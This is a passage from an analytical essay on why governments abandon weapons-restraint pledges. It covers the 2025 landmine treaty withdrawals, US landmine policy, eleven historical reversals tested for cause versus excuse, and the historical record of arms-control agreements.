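Norway has stayed in the treaty, although it also has Russian troops across its border. Its officials could see the same Russian minefields in Ukraine as their Finnish counterparts. These facts were therefore not enough to make a government leave. Geography may account for much of the difference. Norway's border with Russia is in the Arctic and about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres. The Baltic states are small and could lose much of their territory quickly. Norway also hosted the final negotiations on the treaty in 1997, and leaving would probably embarrass it more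 than it embarrassed Latvia. One comparison can't show which of these mattered most, but they all concern Norway's own position rather than Russia's use of mines.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in 2005, couldn't leave it in 2025 because it was at war. On 29 June President Zelensky announced that he had signed a decree proposing withdrawal. In July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that when Ukraine joined, "such circumstances did not exist and could not have been foreseen".

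This resembles a recognised argument in treaty law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty if a fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed its obligations. ICDS doubts that the argument works here. The landmine treaty is meant to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict, so war is exactly the circumstance its drafters had in mind. If an invasion justified suspension, the bar on wartime withdrawal would have little effect.

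The other members rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in Geneva in December, which Ukraine did not attend. They wrote in the final report that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They were milder about the five lawful withdrawals, expressing "regret" and calling them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that this wording was too weak. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, also calls the withdrawals legal and the suspension unlawful.

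Of the countries discussed here, Ukraine had the strongest reason to cite a rival's use of mines. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of them gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", and the facts support this. But Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since 2022, well before it gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025, and had received more from the United States in 2024, both in violation of the treaty. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch called the proposed withdrawal a symbolic move "to gain political cover".

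### American policy since 2014

The United States never joined the treaty. Its restraint has depended on presidential policy, which each new president can replace. For years its officials defended staying out by saying they needed mines in Korea, though the Stimson Center points out that the mines in the demilitarised zone now belong to South Korean forces. American troops last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and have used only one since, in Afghanistan in 2002.

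| Date | President | Change in policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Obama | No new mines, no use outside Korea, and an aim of joining the treaty |
| January 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |
| June 2022 | Biden | Limit to Korea restored, exports ruled out, and an aim of joining the treaty |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Two transfers to Ukraine, described as a limited exception |
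| December 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere again |

Russian conduct explains little of the change in American landmine policy. Obama adopted the limit three months after Russia annexed Crimea, and Biden restored it four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Russian aggression or mines had driven American policy, both presidents should have loosened it instead. Trump's reversals of 2020 and 2025 did not follow any new use of mines against American troops.

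The White House said in 2020 that Obama's limits on landmines could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries". *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), the Pentagon's memo of 31 January, cited "long-term, strategic competition". On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's second-term defence secretary, signed the memo that replaced it for the renamed department (Department of War, 2025). He referred to "one of the most dangerous security environments in its history", but copied the military argument almost word for word from the 2020 memo. Neither memo names a rival country or mentions a rival's mines.

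A change of president doesn't fully explain these policy changes either. Trump took three years to change Obama's policy, and the Biden administration at first kept the 2020 rules while it studied them, as Roque reported in *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now*. The 2024 transfers are the clearest exception, because Biden departed from his own policy. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Ukraine needed help to slow the Russian advance. Officials added that Russia was relying more and more on infantry to attack Ukrainian positions, according to Mutalov's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (2024). A rival's conduct does seem to be the cause here, but the conduct was the way Russian troops attacked rather than their use of mines. The transfers also ended a 32-year export moratorium, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call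 for the defense*.

### The memo of December 2025 and its review

Hegseth's memo ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days and put an interim policy into force at once. He had already decided most of what the review should recommend. He expected the new policy to contain no geographic limits, to let the senior commanders of American forces in each region authorise the use of mines, and to stop the destruction of mines that were still safe and working.

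The interim policy kept some limits. American forces may use only "non-persistent" mines, which destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them if this fails. Commanders may authorise them in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and must tell the defence secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The policy also bars transfers except as American law provides. The Washington Post's account, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, says that Trump also ended the programme that helps other countries clear mines, but the memo only cancels Biden's presidential memorandum, whose title names the programme, and tells officials to consult the State Department about the programme's future.

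The 90 days ran out on 2 March 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new policy since then. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), published on 2 March, described the restrictions as already rolled back. That was true whatever the review had found, because interim rules had replaced the restrictions in December, before the review that was meant to inform the change. The interim rules remain in force until Hegseth signs a replacement.

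### What mines are worth and whom they hurt

A minefield delays attackers and steers them towards places where artillery and drones can hit them. It also lets an army hold a long front with fewer soldiers, which matters to countries as small as the Baltic states. In 2022 Russia began a fortified line of more than 800 kilometres in southern Ukraine, with dense minefields, and ICDS credits the line with a significant part in blunting the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. ICDS thinks similar obstacles could slow a Russian attempt to close the Suwałki Corridor, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania. It also expects the announcements themselves to help deter an attack.

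The evidence is weaker than it looks, because this military argument covers mines in general, as ICDS acknowledges, and the treaty never banned anti-tank mines. The case for withdrawal depends on how much an army gains by adding anti-personnel mines to the anti-tank mines, artillery and drones it already has. We can't tell this from the defensive line of 2023, because Russia used all of them together. The American argument of 2024 about infantry attacks is more relevant, since anti-tank mines do little against soldiers on foot. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the United States faces no threat "for which land mines are on balance useful". He may be right about the United States, which has oceans on two sides, but his argument has little bearing on Estonia.

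People oppose mines because of whom they hurt and for how long. ABC News reports that Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most in five years and up from 6,279 in 2024. Some 84 per cent of the 2025 casualties were civilians. *Truly barbaric number of people killed or maimed by landmines hits* (ScheerPost, 2025) reports a total of 165,724 recorded since 1999. These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the toll of anti-personnel mines. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, made up half of the 2025 total.

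A defender of the withdrawals can reply that the Baltic states intend to lay mines only if fighting begins, that all five countries have promised to keep obeying the laws of war, and that European armies would keep better records than the militias in Myanmar. Human Rights Watch responds that people in Finland and Poland, two of the five, still ask the authorities to remove mines and other explosives left over from the Second World War, more than 80 years later.

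The other main reply is that American mines rarely stay active after their set period. Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2020) that the chance of this was 6 in a million. Critics doubt that figure. The Stimson Center notes that the United States last made the mines in 1997, so their failure rates are now unpredictable. Of a million mines laid, the Pentagon's rate would leave 6 active, while a failure rate of 1 in 100, chosen here only for illustration, would leave 10,000. Even a mine that works perfectly can be set off by a child as well as a soldier during the weeks before it destroys itself.

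Critics also fear the example these decisions set. Patrick Leahy, a former senator who wrote the American export ban, said the 2025 policy "invites other nations to do the same". In June 2025, 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, appealed to the five countries to stay in the treaty. Canada regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and threats to its other neighbours.

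### Production since the exits

Finland has gone furthest towards having mines again. Its army began preparing a purchase as soon as the withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and wants one million anti-personnel mines from Finnish manufacturers, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Finland had finished destroying the same number eleven years earlier. The army has set aside about €100 million, or roughly €100 a mine, and hopes that production will start in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the army staff said that about half a dozen companies could make the mines, but in October the army was still gauging their interest and had signed no contract for Finnish-made mines. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) links the plan to Russia's military build-up near NATO's northern flank.

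Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines. The Baltic states have started building a defensive belt along their borders with Russia and Belarus, up to 50 kilometres deep in places, but its first elements are bunkers and anti-tank barriers. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found that the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had newly used anti-personnel mines. It does not list any of the five states that withdrew.

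The United States seems to have laid mines again, though of a type the treaty allows. *Understanding Landmines*, by the American Quaker lobbying group FCNL, reports that weapons experts identified American anti-tank mines scattered over a village near Shiraz, Iran, in March 2026. This was the first major American use of such mines since 1991.

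## Whether the rival's conduct is the cause or the excuse

Estonia blamed Russia's war on Ukraine when it left the landmine treaty, and the dates support its account. Admiral Nimitz attributed America's unrestricted submarine warfare to Japan's attacks of 7 December 1941, but the American navy had decided to order it before the attacks. The two public explanations sound alike, but the difference matters for forecasting whether a pledge will last. Restraining a rival protects a pledge if governments drop pledges because of what rivals do, but mostly doesn't if they drop them for their own reasons and cite the rival afterwards.

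### Three readings of the same reason

One way to tell whether the rival's conduct was the cause or the excuse is to ask what the government would have done if the rival had held back. If the conduct caused the reversal, the government would have kept its pledge. If it was an excuse, the government would have reversed at about the same time anyway and given another explanation.

The rival's conduct can also remove a political obstacle to a reversal that some in the government already want. A cabinet, a parliament or an ally may block them until the rival acts. Without that act they would have waited longer, and might never have succeeded. The same event can also affect people differently. The German admirals had wanted unrestricted submarine warfare for almost a year when the Allies refused Germany's peace offer in December 1916, but the refusal may have changed the chancellor's mind.

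### Four tests

The timing test is whether the government decided to abandon its pledge before the rival acted. If it did, the rival's act cannot have caused the decision. The test requires evidence of a decision, such as an order or a fixed date, and not just a plan, because armed forces plan for many things they never do. A later decision does not prove that the rival's act was the cause, because the government may have been waiting for a pretext.

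The matching test is whether a government that reverses its pledge goes further than its rival did. One that goes much further has probably found another use for the weapon, though it may also be trying to frighten the rival into stopping.

The comparison test is whether others facing the same rival kept the pledge. If they did, the rival's conduct wasn't enough to end it, though some may have had no choice. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) lists Belgium as keeping the rules on gas in the First World War while Germany broke them, but Belgium probably lacked the means to retaliate.

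The turnover test checks whether policy changes with the party in office. If a limit is loosened under one party and tightened under another while the rival's conduct stays the same, the changes are due more to the party than to the rival. The test is of little use in wartime, when elections rarely change the governing party.

### Eleven reversals compared

| Reversal | Timing | Matching | Comparison | Turnover | Verdict |
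|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Germany, 1915 | Trials over by January | Lethal gas in answer to tear gas | Britain, whose enemy had also fired irritants, refused to use them that winter | Same government | Excuse. The army wanted to break a stalemate and was short of explosives. |
| Gas, Britain, 1915 | Decided after Ypres | Chlorine for chlorine at first | Belgium used none | Same government | Cause. The army had turned down even an irritant before Ypres. |
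| Bombing of the Ruhr, Britain, May 1940 | Plan months old, permission the day after Rotterdam | Industry, not a city centre | Germany did not answer British raids that month | New prime minister on 10 May, but the cabinet still refused on 11 May | Obstacle removed. Rotterdam helped the Air Staff get a permission it had sought all winter. |
| Bombing of Berlin, Britain, August 1940 | Churchill raised the idea in July | About 100 bombers in answer to 12 | As above | Same government | Probably an excuse. Churchill had good reason to suspect that the raid on London was a mistake. |
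| Bombing of London, Germany, September 1940 | Hitler lifted his ban after the raids on Berlin | Far heavier than those raids | No clear comparison | Same government | Obstacle removed. Berlin ended the ban, but the plan to defeat Britain explains the scale. |
| Submarines, Germany, 1917 | Navy had asked a year earlier | Torpedoes in answer to a blockade | Germany itself had made the pledge under the same blockade | Same chancellor | Excuse. The navy expected to win within five months. |
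| Submarines, United States, 1941 | Settled by September | Far beyond Japan's attacks on merchant ships | No clear comparison | Same president | Excuse. The order would have gone out however the war began. |
| Drone exports, United States, 2020 and 2025 | Chinese sales came first | Fits China's large drones, not Turkey's small ones | Some members of the missile regime refused to relax the rule | Both changes came under Trump | Partly the cause. Refused buyers did turn to China, but other members did not want the change. |
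| Armed drones, Germany, 2021–22 | Agreed three months before the invasion of Ukraine | Meant for missions abroad, not against Russia | No clear comparison | New coalition | Obstacle removed, at most. The invasion may have hurried the vote. |
| Landmines, five European states, 2025 | After the invasion, but long after Russia's first use of mines in Ukraine | Well short of Russia's use so far | Norway stayed | Five governments moved within months of each other | Cause, though the cause was the invasion and not the mines. |
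| Landmines, United States, 2020 and 2025 | No new use against American troops | No limit by place | In 2020 all Russia's NATO neighbours kept the ban | Tightened by Obama and Biden, loosened by Trump | Excuse. Policy mostly followed the president, and neither memo named a rival. |

The rival's conduct was plainly the cause in only two of the eleven cases. The eleven are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so the count is a poor guide to how common excuses are. In those two cases there is evidence of earlier restraint that involved a sacrifice. The British army had refused a weapon its own chemists offered, and Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a government meant its pledge.

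Berlin is the least certain case. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) argues that Churchill may have known the raid on London was an accident and wanted a reason to bomb cities. Its most striking evidence is a claim that Britain had intercepted Hitler's order against bombing London, but this rests on an uncorroborated interview in a book by David Irving, whom the High Court in London later found to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Legro's other evidence is better. The raid involved twelve aircraft, did light damage and killed four people, so it did not look like a deliberate change of policy. Churchill had also discussed bombing Berlin in July and given a planning date of 1 September. But he meant it as a way to answer attacks on London, and he wanted to wait for longer nights and new bombers, so the date may only show when a raid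 would become practical.

### Legro and military culture

In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro uses organisational culture, the shared beliefs in a military service about the right way to fight, to explain why limits on submarines, bombing and gas held or failed in the Second World War. A service whose culture suits a forbidden weapon will treat an incident as proof that the enemy has broken the rules, while a service that dislikes the weapon will play the incident down.

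The 1994 article tests this on accidents and ambiguous incidents, where the provocation is unclear and each side's interpretation is therefore evidence of what it wanted. Germany did not reply in kind to the British raids of May 1940. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost his head under the pressure of battle. The German air force saw its role mainly as supporting the army, and had neither the aircraft nor the plans for a long campaign against cities. The Royal Air Force had taught since the 1920s that bombing could break an enemy's will, and its chief at the time, Hugh Trenchard, put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times the material effect. After German crews bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain retaliated against Berlin, while Germany punished the crews by transferring them to the infantry.

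The German and British submarine services also behaved differently. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* against Hitler's explicit orders, killing 112 people. The evening was clear and the submarine was close, but its captain had trained for attacks on trade. That December the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced, and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. The *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed the *Bremen* because the liner was carrying troops. British submariners had trained mainly for reconnaissance and attacks on warships.

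The sinking of the *Athenia* also complicates Dönitz's defence at Nuremberg. Britain took it as deliberate and introduced defensive measures for its merchant ships, which German submariners then cited when they asked for permission to attack without restriction. At least part of the British conduct that Germany blamed therefore followed a German mistake.

Germany and the Allies both tried to avoid having a reason to use gas. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing several Germans. The German army assumed that no senior Polish officer had ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1940 the British War Office decided that if Italy used gas in Ethiopia, "Publicity should not (repeat not) be given to the fact". In December 1943 a German bomb hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that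 was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The raid and the gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, but the Allies tried to hide the release.

Legro compares the predictions of four theories with seven outcomes. The cultural theory predicted all seven correctly. The more common view, that military organisations push for escalation whenever they have routines for using a weapon, predicted three correctly. The result is impressive but fragile, because Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes himself, and all seven outcomes come from one war between two countries.

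Legro's theory explains the American decision of 1941 poorly. He names the United States among the countries whose navies neglected the submarine, so the theory predicts restraint, but American planners gave up their restrictive doctrine within about a year. Britain likewise gave up its restraint with submarines in the spring of 1940, and its army's dislike of gas would probably not have stopped Britain from gassing German troops if they had landed on English beaches. Culture seems to be a better predictor of how a service interprets an ambiguous incident than of what a government will do when it fears defeat.

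### Morrow's count of reciprocity

Morrow studied reciprocity, the tendency of each side to match the other's conduct, in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and Hyeran Jo paired each state with every enemy it fought and graded its conduct towards that enemy on nine subjects, including gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. They combined scores for how serious and how frequent the violations were into four levels of compliance. They also recorded who authorised the violations, how clearly the violations broke the law, and when they began. In the 947 cases with enough evidence to grade, compliance was full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent, low in 21 per cent and absent in 6 per cent.

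Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compared each state's level with its enemy's in 1,066 cases, counting every pair once from each side. The levels were the same in 580 cases (54 per cent) and no more than one level apart in more than 90 per cent. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, about a third of cases would have matched exactly, given how many fell at each level.

Ratifying a treaty had little effect by itself. States that had ratified the relevant treaty complied fully in 41 per cent of cases, and states that had not did so in 40 per cent. Morrow then used a statistical model to separate the influences on compliance, correcting for the effect of each side's conduct on the other's. When both sides had ratified, each responded to the other's conduct between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly than in other cases. In that situation, a change in the enemy's conduct from full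 compliance to none lowered a state's own compliance by about one level, roughly the difference between compliance with the rules on gas and compliance with the rules on civilians. Democracies that had ratified complied more, but democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. Bombing, which no treaty in force covered, accounted for about a third of the latter group's extra misconduct. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the published article from the same research, also reports that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity.

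Morrow's dates bear directly on the timing test. The risk of a first violation was highest on the first day of a war and had fallen to an eighth of that level after a year. In Morrow's model, once one side had broken a rule, there was almost a five-sixths chance that the other would break it within five days. Morrow warns that this doesn't show that the second violation was retaliation. Speed can even suggest that the violation was planned beforehand. Britain's reply to German gas was genuine retaliation and took months, while the American submarine order went out within hours because the navy had prepared it. Soldiers can start killing prisoners without preparation, but a new weapon or an unrestricted campaign usually needs it.

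Morrow also examined seventeen cases in which a state committed serious violations early in a war although the model had predicted that it would not. In at least eleven, the violator stood to gain even if its victim retaliated. Italy, for example, bombed Ethiopia, which had too few aircraft to retaliate. He found only seven cases of deliberate restraint against an enemy that broke the rules often and seriously, all concerning the treatment of the wounded.

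The study has two weaknesses for judging motives. Each grade covers a whole war, so the grades don't show the order of events. The dates also depend on which event is treated as the start. Morrow dates Germany's first use of gas on the Western Front to the chlorine attack at Ypres, leaving out the irritant shells and grenades of 1914.

### Price and the erosion of norms

The political scientist Richard Price attributes restraint in using gas to a taboo, a shared belief that its use is unacceptable. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation can't explain why governments held back in Korea, Indochina or Vietnam, where the enemy could not have responded with gas. They argue that leaders dreaded gas more than incendiary bombs, which did enormous damage, because decades of treaties and public condemnation had set gas apart, so armies never came to treat it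 as an ordinary weapon.

The taboo on chemical weapons was weak at first. In Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price observes that the delegates of 1899 gave up nothing important, because gas shells did not yet exist, and that governments at first broke the taboo more often than they honoured it. In the BackStory interview *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he says that users who refused to admit what they had done "contributed in a curious way" to the idea that gas was aberrant. Japan's 1944 denial fits this well. In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price accepts that the taboo has a drawback, because singling out gas helps to make other weapons look normal.

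The argument is weaker on the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald offer the Pacific as a case where the United States refrained from using gas without any threat of retaliation, but fear of Japanese and German retaliation was part of the reason there too. A taboo also doesn't explain when restraint breaks. By Morrow's dating, Italy used gas in 1935, Japan in 1937 and Iraq in 1983, when the taboo should have been strong.

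Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that a rule unravels when states see others break it without punishment. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over whether a rule applies to a case from disputes over whether the rule is right, and consider the second kind more dangerous. Germany's argument about cylinders in 1915 was a dispute over application, and governments responded by writing a broader ban. The American reinterpretation of the missile regime was also about application, but that rule lost much of its force for drones while the United States went on praising it. Repeated disputes over application can apparently weaken a rule as much as an open attack on it.

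### Where the accounts conflict

Morrow, Legro and Price each try to explain why limits on gas held better than limits on bombing. Morrow argues that only commanders can issue gas, so a single soldier can't start a cycle of revenge with it, whereas any soldier can shoot a prisoner. Legro points to officers who resented civilian chemists and thought gas would slow them down, while Price points to moral and legal condemnation. The officers' dislike of gas and the moral condemnation of it would both have left armies short of equipment and training, so the neglect of gas between the wars doesn't show which mattered more.

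Morrow's figures also overstate compliance with the rule against gas. He assumed that any state could have made gas, so he counted a state as complying if specialist histories did not report that it had used any. Many countries that never owned a gas shell therefore count as complying. For bombing, by contrast, he left out states that had no air force.

On the bombing war, Legro would point to May 1940, when Germany did not retaliate for British raids, which contradicts the simple theory that states match their rivals' conduct. Morrow would grade the war as a whole, and because both countries had bombed cities heavily by 1945, their conduct would look like reciprocity. Both readings can be right, because Germany's restraint lasted only a few months of a bombing war that went on for years.

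### When an excuse still matters

A reason given in public can affect events even when it isn't the motive. The bombing of Rotterdam gave supporters of the Ruhr raids an argument that the remaining doubters in the British cabinet could accept. Where a government has to persuade such doubters, restraining the rival may protect the pledge even if some officials are only waiting for a pretext.

The law also gives weight to a rival's conduct as a reason for abandoning restraint. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), a legal history, argues that the rules themselves have allowed one side to suspend or end its compliance when the other breaks them. The Nuremberg tribunal took Allied conduct at sea into account when sentencing Dönitz, although that conduct could not have motivated everything he had ordered.

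There is some evidence that the public also cares about reciprocity. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

A government that says its enemy did something first also concedes that doing it first would have been wrong. That concession can help preserve the rule after the war, as it did for gas when the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use. The reason American officials gave for selling more drones had no such effect, because they complained about losing customers, not about China breaking a rule.

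Having to give an excuse restrains a government only if someone can reject the excuse before the government acts. The United States had no chance to do that in January 1917, because Germany gave its reason only hours before its submarines began to attack.

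## How often pledges fail, and what makes them last

Histories of war cover far more broken pledges than kept ones. Historians have written a great deal about Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, but the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, has received little attention because its members appear to have kept it. A list of eleven reversals, from German gas in 1915 to American landmines in 2025, can help explain why governments reverse their pledges, but it can't show how often they do, because it leaves out the pledges they kept.

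This selection bias can badly distort a forecast. Suppose governments reverse 20 per cent of their pledges, and historians write about 90 per cent of the reversals but only 10 per cent of the kept pledges. Out of every 100 pledges, historians would describe 18 of the 20 reversals and 8 of the 80 kept pledges. A forecaster who relied on those 26 cases would estimate a reversal rate of 69 per cent.

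Governments have mostly kept the pledges they made in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of other authors' work, counts nine nuclear-armed states in 2023, only three of which acquired the weapons after the treaty took effect. Of those three, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea is the only country that has withdrawn from it.

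The opposite error is also possible, because nobody can count a secret breach until someone exposes it.

### A count of 37 agreements

Scharre and Lamberth end their survey with a table in which they judge whether each past attempt at arms control succeeded. The table has 12 entries from 1868 to 1945 and 25 from later years, plus seven older ones, such as the medieval ban on the crossbow.

They mark four of the twelve early entries as failed: the 1899 ban on gas shells, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, an attempted ban on submarines, and the rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships. They call two more short-lived, the balloon declaration and the naval limits that began in 1922. Counting those two as failures makes six out of twelve, or 50 per cent. Of the 25 later entries, they call the 1980 rules on laying mines unsuccessful and say that three treaties collapsed: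 the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) and the 1991 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That makes four failures out of 25, or 16 per cent.

Four of these entries were never pledges. Governments never ratified the submarine ban, and the restraint on sawback bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs was tacit. Without these four, the early rate is still 50 per cent and the later rate is 17 per cent.

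Some of the ratings are also generous. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Hague rule against poison a success and the Hague ban on gas shells a failure, although the chlorine attack at Ypres arguably broke the first rule more clearly than the second. They also rate the 1899 ban on expanding bullets a success, but Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that many colonial powers claimed it applied only to wars among European nations.

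Events since 2022 make the later record look worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Lithuania left the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, and five countries have left the landmine treaty. It seems reasonable to count the nuclear limits as ended, as Scharre and Lamberth did for the treaty on missile defences. Counting the other two treaties as failures would be harsh, since each still has more than 100 members.

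| Way of counting | 1868–1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| As Scharre and Lamberth judged in 2022 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Only limits that governments publicly promised | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| The same, with the poison rule as a failure | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| The same, with the nuclear limits as ended | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| The same, with mines and cluster munitions as failures | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

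The early failure rate is about twice the later one or higher, however the entries are sorted. Part of the gap could come from the age of the pledges. Dividing the number of failures by the years the limits were in force adjusts for this. By a rough count, the ten early pledges were in force for a combined 290 years, counting each until it failed or until 1945. Five failed, or about 1.7 per cent a year. The 23 later pledges had been in force for a combined 900 years or so by 2022, and four failed, or about 0.4 per cent a year. At those rates, an early pledge had a 16 per cent chance of failing within ten years and a later one a 4 per cent chance.

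Pledges do not fail at a steady rate, however. Seven of the early limits were in force in August 1914, and governments had broken three of them by April 1915. The pledges made since 1945 have not been through a war between great powers, so their low failure rate is weak evidence of whether they would last in one.

The failure rate also depends on which governments are counted. Of the 167 countries that have joined the landmine treaty, five have left, or 3 per cent. But among the six NATO members that border Russia, five have left, or 83 per cent. The rate among governments in a similar position is a better guide to what a particular government will do, even though it rests on fewer cases.

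### What the count leaves out

An agreement can fail without any government reversing a pledge and blaming a rival. Scharre and Lamberth mark ten entries as failed, short-lived or collapsed, and in six of them a government blamed a rival's conduct. But it accused the rival of using the capability that the pledge ruled out in only three of those six (gas, bombing and the INF Treaty). In the other three, Germany blamed the British blockade for its submarine campaign, the United States left the treaty on missile defences because of long-range missiles in North Korea and Iran, and Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, probably because of American plans to put missile defences in eastern Europe. By this count, an accusation that a rival had used the prohibited capability accompanied the end of three limits out of 37, or 8 per cent.

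That figure is probably too low, because some lines combine several agreements. Scharre and Lamberth put five nuclear treaties on one line and call them successful. One of the five was SALT II, signed in 1979, which the United States never ratified but said it would observe. In 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that the United States would no longer keep to the treaty's limits.

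The list also omits most unilateral policies. After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned type unless the United States did so first. In August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound, citing American deployments. Scharre and Lamberth mention the United States' 2022 promise not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but do not score it. A full list of such policies would probably have a higher failure rate than the treaties do, because a government can drop its own policy without giving notice. American policy on landmines has changed direction three times since 2014.

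Some weapons disappear without any pledge. In the 1970s several governments tried and failed to ban flechettes, small steel darts that a shell scatters by the thousand. The United States had still phased them out by the 1980s, probably because cluster munitions worked better. If the ban had passed, the disappearance of flechettes would now look like successful arms control.

### Three lists of factors

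The flechette example comes from the legal scholar Sean Watts, whose *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons* (2015) looked for features of a weapon that make governments willing to limit it. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined his findings with her own historical study to list twelve features of successful bans. Scharre and Lamberth built on both papers. They distinguish how desirable a limit is from how feasible it is, and judge desirability by weighing the weapon's military value against its horror.

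| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | The most important factor. Governments keep weapons that reach otherwise safe targets or win wars | A ban is likelier if the weapon is ineffective or something else does the same job | The most important factor in desirability |
| Horror | Wounds that doctors can't treat by normal methods, and public notoriety | Needless injury, harm to civilians, and public notoriety | Needless suffering, harm to civilians, and danger to political stability |
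| Clarity | Not on the list | A clear and narrow ban | A simple line, preferably a ban on the whole weapon |
| Ability to comply | Not on the list | Not on the list | Armies can keep the rule in combat |
| Verification | Not on the list | Others can identify violations | Others can see enough, with or without inspections |
| Number of parties | Not on the list | Enough governments commit themselves | The fewer governments needed, the better |
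| Novelty and spread | Armies have not yet adopted the weapon widely | The weapon is familiar, and armies have not yet adopted it | An earlier ban on something similar helps |

All three rank military value at or near the top. The recent departures from the landmine treaty support that ranking, and the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* concludes from them that a weapon's utility can outweigh humanitarian aims.

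The lists share a weakness because their makers already knew how each case had ended when they judged the weapon. It is easy to call a weapon ineffective once armies have given it up. Twelve yes-or-no features also allow 4,096 combinations, and only 37 modern cases exist to test them on, so some features will fit the record by chance. Watts found that disruptive weapons, those that threaten the position of the powerful, usually escape regulation. Yet governments banned poison, which threatened kings more than most weapons did. Watts explains this exception by arguing that poison disrupted politics but not the battlefield.

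The sources disagree about verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, calls verification mechanisms essential. Scharre and Lamberth think that governments need some way to observe each other, but not necessarily a formal one. Neither the 1899 ban on expanding bullets nor the Geneva Protocol of 1925 provided for inspections, and the ban on putting nuclear weapons on the seabed relies on each member's own observation. The United States had opposed inspecting every seabed installation because that would have given Soviet inspectors access to its other military equipment.

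Agreements with few parties may be less likely to last, although Scharre and Lamberth treat a small number of parties as an advantage and two governments can agree more easily than fifty. Four of the later entries in their table cover treaties between Washington and Moscow or between their alliances, on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, long-range nuclear forces and conventional forces. All four limits have ended. Of the other 19 later promises, only the 1980 rules on mines had failed by 2022. A treaty with two members ends when one of them leaves, while the landmine treaty lost five and still binds 162. A two-party treaty also doesn't limit third countries, and Scharre and Lamberth see this as the main reason these limits collapsed after the Cold War.

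### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Crootof calls this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. When she wrote twenty years later, no member had broken it and no state had used such a laser in war.

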